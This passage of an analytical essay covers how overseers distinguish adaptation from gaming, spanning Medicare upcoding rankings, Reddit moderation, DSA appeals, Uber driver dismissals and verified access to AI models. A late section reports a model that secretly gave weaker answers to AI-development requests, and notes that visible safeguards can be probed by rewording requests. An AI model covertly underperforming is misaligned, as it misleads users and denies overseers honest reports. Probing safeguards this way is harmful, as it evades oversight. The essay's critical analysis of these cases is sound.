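| Four parts, unequal weight | 24 | 1 |

In the hardest version, the best plan gave eight hours to the interview and none to the LinkedIn profile. On average, participants gave the interview about four hours too few and the profile nearly two hours too many. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute much of this to a known bias toward underrating large weights and overrating small ones. Difficulty with the arithmetic seems to me at least as likely an explanation, because the value of an hour changed so much along the way.

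In either case, pointless or excessive changes are poor evidence of a hidden motive, because most of these participants could see the full rule and still spent hours on things that hardly counted.

### Ranking instead of measuring

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) prove in *Who's Gaming the System?* that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how willing each person or company is to game. Their main example is American health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for customers with more diagnoses. An insurer can therefore profit by reporting illnesses that its customers don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

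Chang and colleagues give each insurer a deterrence value, which measures how strongly the costs and risks of exaggeration hold it back. An insurer with a low value games readily. Each insurer chooses what share of its customers to report as ill to maximise the payment minus the deterrence value times the cost of exaggerating. In their example, the payment equals the reported share and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so the best exaggeration for the insurer is 1 divided by twice the deterrence value.

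| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True deterrence value | 10 | 30 |
| Customers who are really ill | 5% | 12% |
| Customers it reports as ill | 10% | about 14% |
| Lowest deterrence value that fits the report | 5 | 3.66 |

The government sees only the reported shares. If every reported illness were false, Insurer 1 would have a deterrence value of 5 and Insurer 2 a value of 3.66. If every report were true, both values would be infinite. Any values in between are also consistent with the reports, so the reports establish only a lower bound for each insurer. Ranking the insurers by these lower bounds wrongly makes Insurer 2 look like the worse offender. It exaggerates only a third as much as Insurer 1 and reports more illness mainly because its customers are sicker.

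Chang and colleagues solve this by comparing what different insurers would report about the same customers. If Insurer 1 had Insurer 2's customers, it would report 12% plus its usual 5 points, or 17%, while Insurer 2 reports 14%. This comparison ranks the two insurers correctly without measuring either deterrence value. Nobody can observe the swap, so the researchers estimate its result from similar customers that the two insurers actually have.

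The estimate needs strong assumptions. All insurers must face the same payments and the same basic costs of exaggeration, and none may underreport illness. The records must include everything that affects both which insurer people choose and what illnesses they have, and every kind of customer must have some chance of being with each insurer. Any difference that remains must be due to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would look dishonest. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in the quality of care, and that data can't confirm some of their assumptions.

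In simulations where the method's assumptions held and the 20 agents' circumstances differed a great deal, checking the seven agents it ranked most suspicious caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 52%. The advantage disappeared when the agents' circumstances didn't differ.

The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to rank states by how readily their healthcare providers seemed to diagnose diabetes. Four of the five statistics most strongly correlated with a high ranking concerned for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of upcoding. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and the other four were not statistically significant. They had compared the ranking with 104 statistics, so chance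 alone could easily have produced a result like that. A state is also a poor unit for detecting gaming, since it contains thousands of providers who make their own decisions.

A ranking always puts someone at the top, even if everyone is honest. It can help an overseer decide whom to check first, but it can't show how many of the people ranked have done anything wrong. It also needs a lot of data; the simulations used 500 records for each agent. A government may have that many for each of the few hundred insurers it oversees, but a marketplace won't have them for a translator who has completed a dozen contracts. To rank drivers fairly, a ride-hailing company would also have to compare those who wait in the same places. Otherwise, drivers who wait beside tall buildings might be ranked as the worst offenders.

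Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to harm others, and that some people are less able than others to answer an accusation. An individual's gaming may also reflect unfair circumstances more than bad character. They suggest first running the method in the background alongside existing audits, so that overseers can see whom it would flag before anyone acts on the results.

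## Explanations, appeals and permitted routes

Detectors often can't distinguish adaptation from attack because they measure only behaviour. An overseer can also offer people an explanation of the decision, an appeal, or a permitted way to get what they wanted, and watch who takes it. People who are adapting should prefer a permitted route to a workaround. Most attackers should avoid it, because they want something a careful reviewer would refuse. Google's label for paid links works roughly this way, as did the automatic bidding that Gojek added to its own app.

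A permitted route has to give honest people what they need and require something that attackers can't easily supply. A one-click appeal doesn't meet the second requirement, because a spammer can click as easily as anyone else.

Even if attackers appeal less often than harmless people, not appealing is weak evidence that someone is an attacker. In the invented AI service, the detector flagged 95 attackers and about 5,000 harmless people. Suppose half of the harmless people appeal but only a fifth of the attackers do. Then attackers make up about 0.8% of those who appeal and about 3% of those who don't, so about 97% of the people who don't appeal are harmless.

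### What explanations do to later behaviour

Most research on explanations concerns Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities whose volunteer moderators set their own rules. Moderators and their software remove about a fifth of all posts. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted the removal as appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again.

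A companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. It sorted moderators' explanations by topic and linked them to what users did next, including whether moderators removed their later posts. The explanations often taught people the community's norms. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) cites research of this kind as showing that explanations improve users' later behaviour. However, moderators choose whom to write to, and they may make more effort with people who seem to mean well.

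A larger problem is that better behaviour and better hiding can look the same in the data. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. They classified a sharp fall in posting as self-censorship, continued moderation of an unusually large share of a user's posts as resistance, and the absence of both as compliance. This definition of compliance covers users who learn the rule and follow it as well as users who learn to disguise the same material and never get caught. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether explanations lead to real compliance or to circumvention.

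Their results are still of some use to an overseer deciding how to word a notice. Messages from bots led to more compliance and less self-censorship than messages from human moderators or shared team accounts, though this may be because bots deal with easier mistakes, such as a missing tag. Detailed explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. This would make sense if most people who break a formatting rule want to get it right but fewer of those who post harmful material do. But Zhou and colleagues tested 480 such interactions between wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

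Reddit could learn more by asking reviewers to read a random sample of posts that people submitted after receiving an explanation. The explanations taught people something if most of the posts that stayed up followed the rule, but helped them evade it if many contained the old material in disguise.

Explanations also reach users whose own posts weren't removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports that seeing moderators explain another user's removal significantly affects observers' behavior. Public explanations could therefore replace some of the gossip that YouTube's vloggers rely on, and newcomers could read them as easily as established creators, although spammers could read them too.

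### Guidance before posting

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a Reddit feature called Post Guidance, which warns people about a rule while they are still writing. Moderators specify a pattern of text and what should happen when a draft does or doesn't match it. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. A user who leaves it out sees a warning and can't submit the post until they add it. Without the feature, the user might submit the post, have it removed and have to guess why.

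Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the trial in 33 communities over 63 days. They randomly assigned 97,616 people who started a post to have the feature or not, then followed each person for 28 days.

| Outcome per user | Change with Post Guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts that automated moderation removed | −34.9% |
| Posts that other users reported | −9.4% |
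| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |

People submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more posts stayed up, so each submitted post was about 22% more likely to stay up (1.058 divided by 0.87). Posts also received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes. Automatic removals fell partly because Post Guidance stopped some drafts before they reached the software that would have removed them.

The trial also offers some evidence that users weren't just learning to get bad posts past the software. If many had been, human moderators would have had more to remove and readers more to report. But human removals didn't change significantly, and reports fell.

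It is less clear who gave up. The 13% fall in submissions may have come from people whose posts didn't belong in the community, or from honest people who found the message confusing and left. Those who stayed were no more active than before. The communities had also volunteered for the trial, and two of the four researchers worked for Reddit.

The method suits rules like the one about question marks, where meeting the visible requirement is all the moderators want. It is riskier for a list of forbidden words, because a spammer can edit a draft until the warning disappears, before a moderator can see any of it. A sex educator could do the same, instead of sacrificing ten videos to find out which word was the problem.

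### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove or hide their posts or suspend their accounts. Since the law took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, so in most of these reversals the platform had probably misapplied its own rules.

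Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where its staff could see the disputed content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026.

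| What the user complained about | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed the user's post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform left up someone else's harmful post | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the cases behind the 59% involve posts that a user wanted removed, so the figure is a poor guide to false positives. The first two rows are more relevant, but they don't give the platforms' error rates either, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised. An example with two invented platforms shows how misleading an overturn rate can be, even if reviewers never make a mistake.

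| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 50 | 300 |
| Mistaken removals that users appeal | 20 | 30 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 19 | 28 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 52% |

Platform B makes six times as many mistakes as Platform A, but their overturn rates are almost the same. On Platform B, only a tenth of the people with a good case file an appeal, perhaps because the form is hard to find. To measure its error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample of all its removals, including those nobody appealed.

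Many people with a good case never appeal because they don't know anything has happened. In the interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant doubted that moderation could ever count as successful "when most users have no knowledge of it". Another said TikTok's notice only refers to its guidelines and has an appeal button that leads to an unknown process.

The platforms also affect which cases get a proper review. Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions by default, in the user's favour, because the platform hadn't sent the content. Counting these defaults as mistakes would put the platforms' error rate at 88%. The true rate could be higher or lower than the reviewed cases suggest, since platforms may find it easier to send content when they are confident of winning.

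Suspended users do worst. More than 5,000 of their requests were eligible, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes told the centre they couldn't find the post that led to the ban. A user then wins by default, but the centre's decisions aren't binding and the account may stay closed. The centre took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. Someone who earns a living from an Instagram account might reasonably open a second one in the meantime, and Instagram's software could easily flag that as ban evasion.

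### Drivers dismissed by fraud software

Courts have also had to decide what counts as a real review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases against Uber and its Indian rival Ola. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) explains that the group brought the cases for union members in Great Britain and a driver in Portugal. Four drivers contested dismissals for fraud, and others sought the data the companies held about them. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

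Uber argued that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to flag suspected fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków then had to consider other facts before confirming or rejecting the suspicion. Uber didn't show the court how qualified the team's members were or what difference they had made, and it hadn't given three of the four drivers a chance to respond. The court concluded that the review of those three was little more than "a purely symbolic act", so the software had in effect dismissed them.

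The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and its message had described the suspicious behaviour, while its messages to the other three gave no details. The court accepted that a person had probably been involved in the decision. An interview would also help an honest driver whose phone had reported the wrong street, because the driver could explain where the car had been.

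Uber and Ola also objected that explaining their fraud systems would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the systems. According to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found it disproportionate to withhold the information, given the effect of an unexplained dismissal on a worker. BDK Advokati adds that Uber hadn't argued that it needed to refuse completely to protect its secrets. The ruling therefore leaves a company some room to keep part of its method private, as long as it tells drivers something useful.

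The court was judging how Uber had reached its decisions, so its ruling doesn't show whether the drivers had committed fraud. After the drivers won, the court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it didn't comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

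The Dutch data protection authority's fine of August 2026 concerned similar conduct between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), says that no human took part when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's software had flagged some drivers as taking unnecessary detours, or as accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. But a driver might take a detour because a road is closed, or fail to complete a trip because of a flat tyre.

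Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver without human review. It plans to appeal. A short automatic suspension can be reasonable while a gang is defrauding the company, though even a brief one costs an honest driver some income. Uber could reduce that harm by paying drivers it clears for the days they lost.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that companies must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Companies must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. Workers gain the right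 to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas to show why this matters. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of those workers. These figures have the same weakness as appeal statistics, because workers who got their accounts back may be easier to survey than those removed for good, rightly or wrongly.

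Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three, omitting Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

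Drivers in the other countries can still use the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did. But a driver whose income has just stopped can't easily wait for a court. And the requirement that a human decide will achieve little if companies meet it with the kind of review Uber offered in Kraków. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and sees only the software's findings will probably agree with them.

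### Verified access to AI models

AI companies can offer a permitted route before anyone breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme in February. Since a defender and an attacker can send the same request, OpenAI checks the person and the intended work in advance, then relaxes some safeguards for that person.

By mid-2026, when the scheme covered GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access.

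| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for everyone | Standard | Reviewing and repairing code, planning defences |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | More precise, for verified defenders | Confirming reported flaws, analysing malicious software, checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A specialised model with stronger checks on the user and account | Penetration testing, writing exploits, simulated attacks |

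The engineer who wants to know whether her bank's login page is safe shouldn't need special access, because code review is in the first row, but a penetration tester with a signed contract does need it. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the work they plan to do and how much they could strengthen wider cybersecurity. Approval isn't automatic, and a company can't get GPT-5.5-Cyber just by paying for it.

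Several groups with honest aims remain outside:

- A firm that builds security software on OpenAI's models can't pass its special access on to customers.
- A researcher who looks for flaws in other people's systems without permission doesn't qualify, even if they mean to report every flaw to the owner.
- A student with no employer and no published work can apply, but will have less to show than an established professional.

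Approved users are still blocked sometimes, and OpenAI asks them to report mistaken blocks with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. This is better than an appeal button because a reviewer can check the task against the work that OpenAI approved. It also gives testers a reason to report a block instead of rewording the request. The approval scheme's accuracy depends on how many honest applicants OpenAI turns away and how many approved users misuse their access, but OpenAI's description includes neither figure.

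Anthropic also has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but people in countries it doesn't serve can't join them. If a verified tester at an American bank uses a hidden account instead of the approved one, that is suspicious, because the approved one would have worked better for any honest purpose. A hidden account is less suspicious when it belongs to a cancer researcher in an excluded country, who has no approved account to use.

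### The case for hiding some safeguards

Anthropic took the opposite approach with one of Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, without telling users, the model gave weaker answers to requests that seemed to be about developing cutting-edge AI models. It did tell users when it blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. AI researchers called the practice secret sabotage. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

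Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's original reason for hiding the safeguards, which was that "visible safeguards can be probed". If Fable displays a notice for every block, someone can change a request little by little until the notice no longer appears. To prevent this, Anthropic has to block a wider range of requests. When the safeguard is hidden, the person doesn't know which attempts failed, so Anthropic can block a narrower range. Anthropic said this had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives, and warned that users might see more of them after the change to visible safeguards.

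But a false positive does more harm when the user isn't told about it. Suppose the hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers 100 people get, and a visible one wrongly blocks 300 people. The 300 know immediately that they need another model. Some of the 100 may spend weeks on an experiment that the safeguard made Fable design badly. They also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic loses one of the main ways to find out whether its false positives really are rare.

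A hidden safeguard may also mislead the wrong people. A rival AI company can run Fable's code, compare the results with those of other models and notice that something is wrong, while a graduate student is more likely to trust the answer. Once the practice is public, any researcher who gets a poor answer can suspect sabotage, much as creators suspect a shadowban when a video does badly. Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

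Keeping the details of a detector secret is easier to defend when the person still learns about the decision. Uber can tell a driver which trip looked fraudulent without publishing the distance at which a detour becomes suspicious. Even these explanations reveal something about the detector, and they reveal more to a group with many accounts than to an honest driver with one. The gang in Central Java had 53 driver accounts, so it could have collected and compared 53 explanations.

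Attackers can use the other procedures too. They can appeal every ban, since appealing takes little effort, and invent a profession or a research project. They can also obtain accounts that someone else has verified. OpenAI forbids its approved users to share or sell access, but Gojek's rules didn't stop drivers from renting out their accounts. The platform that supplied Claude to life scientists in unsupported countries shows that a similar trade exists in AI.

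Verification still makes an attack harder, and a company that finds misuse can trace it to an account whose owner has something to lose. This will deter a casual thief more than a government, which can supply a real laboratory and real credentials. Capable states are one of the main worries with biological weapons, so verification there must be combined with continued monitoring.

Overseers can also choose procedures that are harder to repeat at scale. A gang can send 53 appeals with a short program. If Grab had asked each driver to discuss a few recent trips before deciding on a ban, the eight people behind those accounts would have had to give 53 interviews about fake trips.
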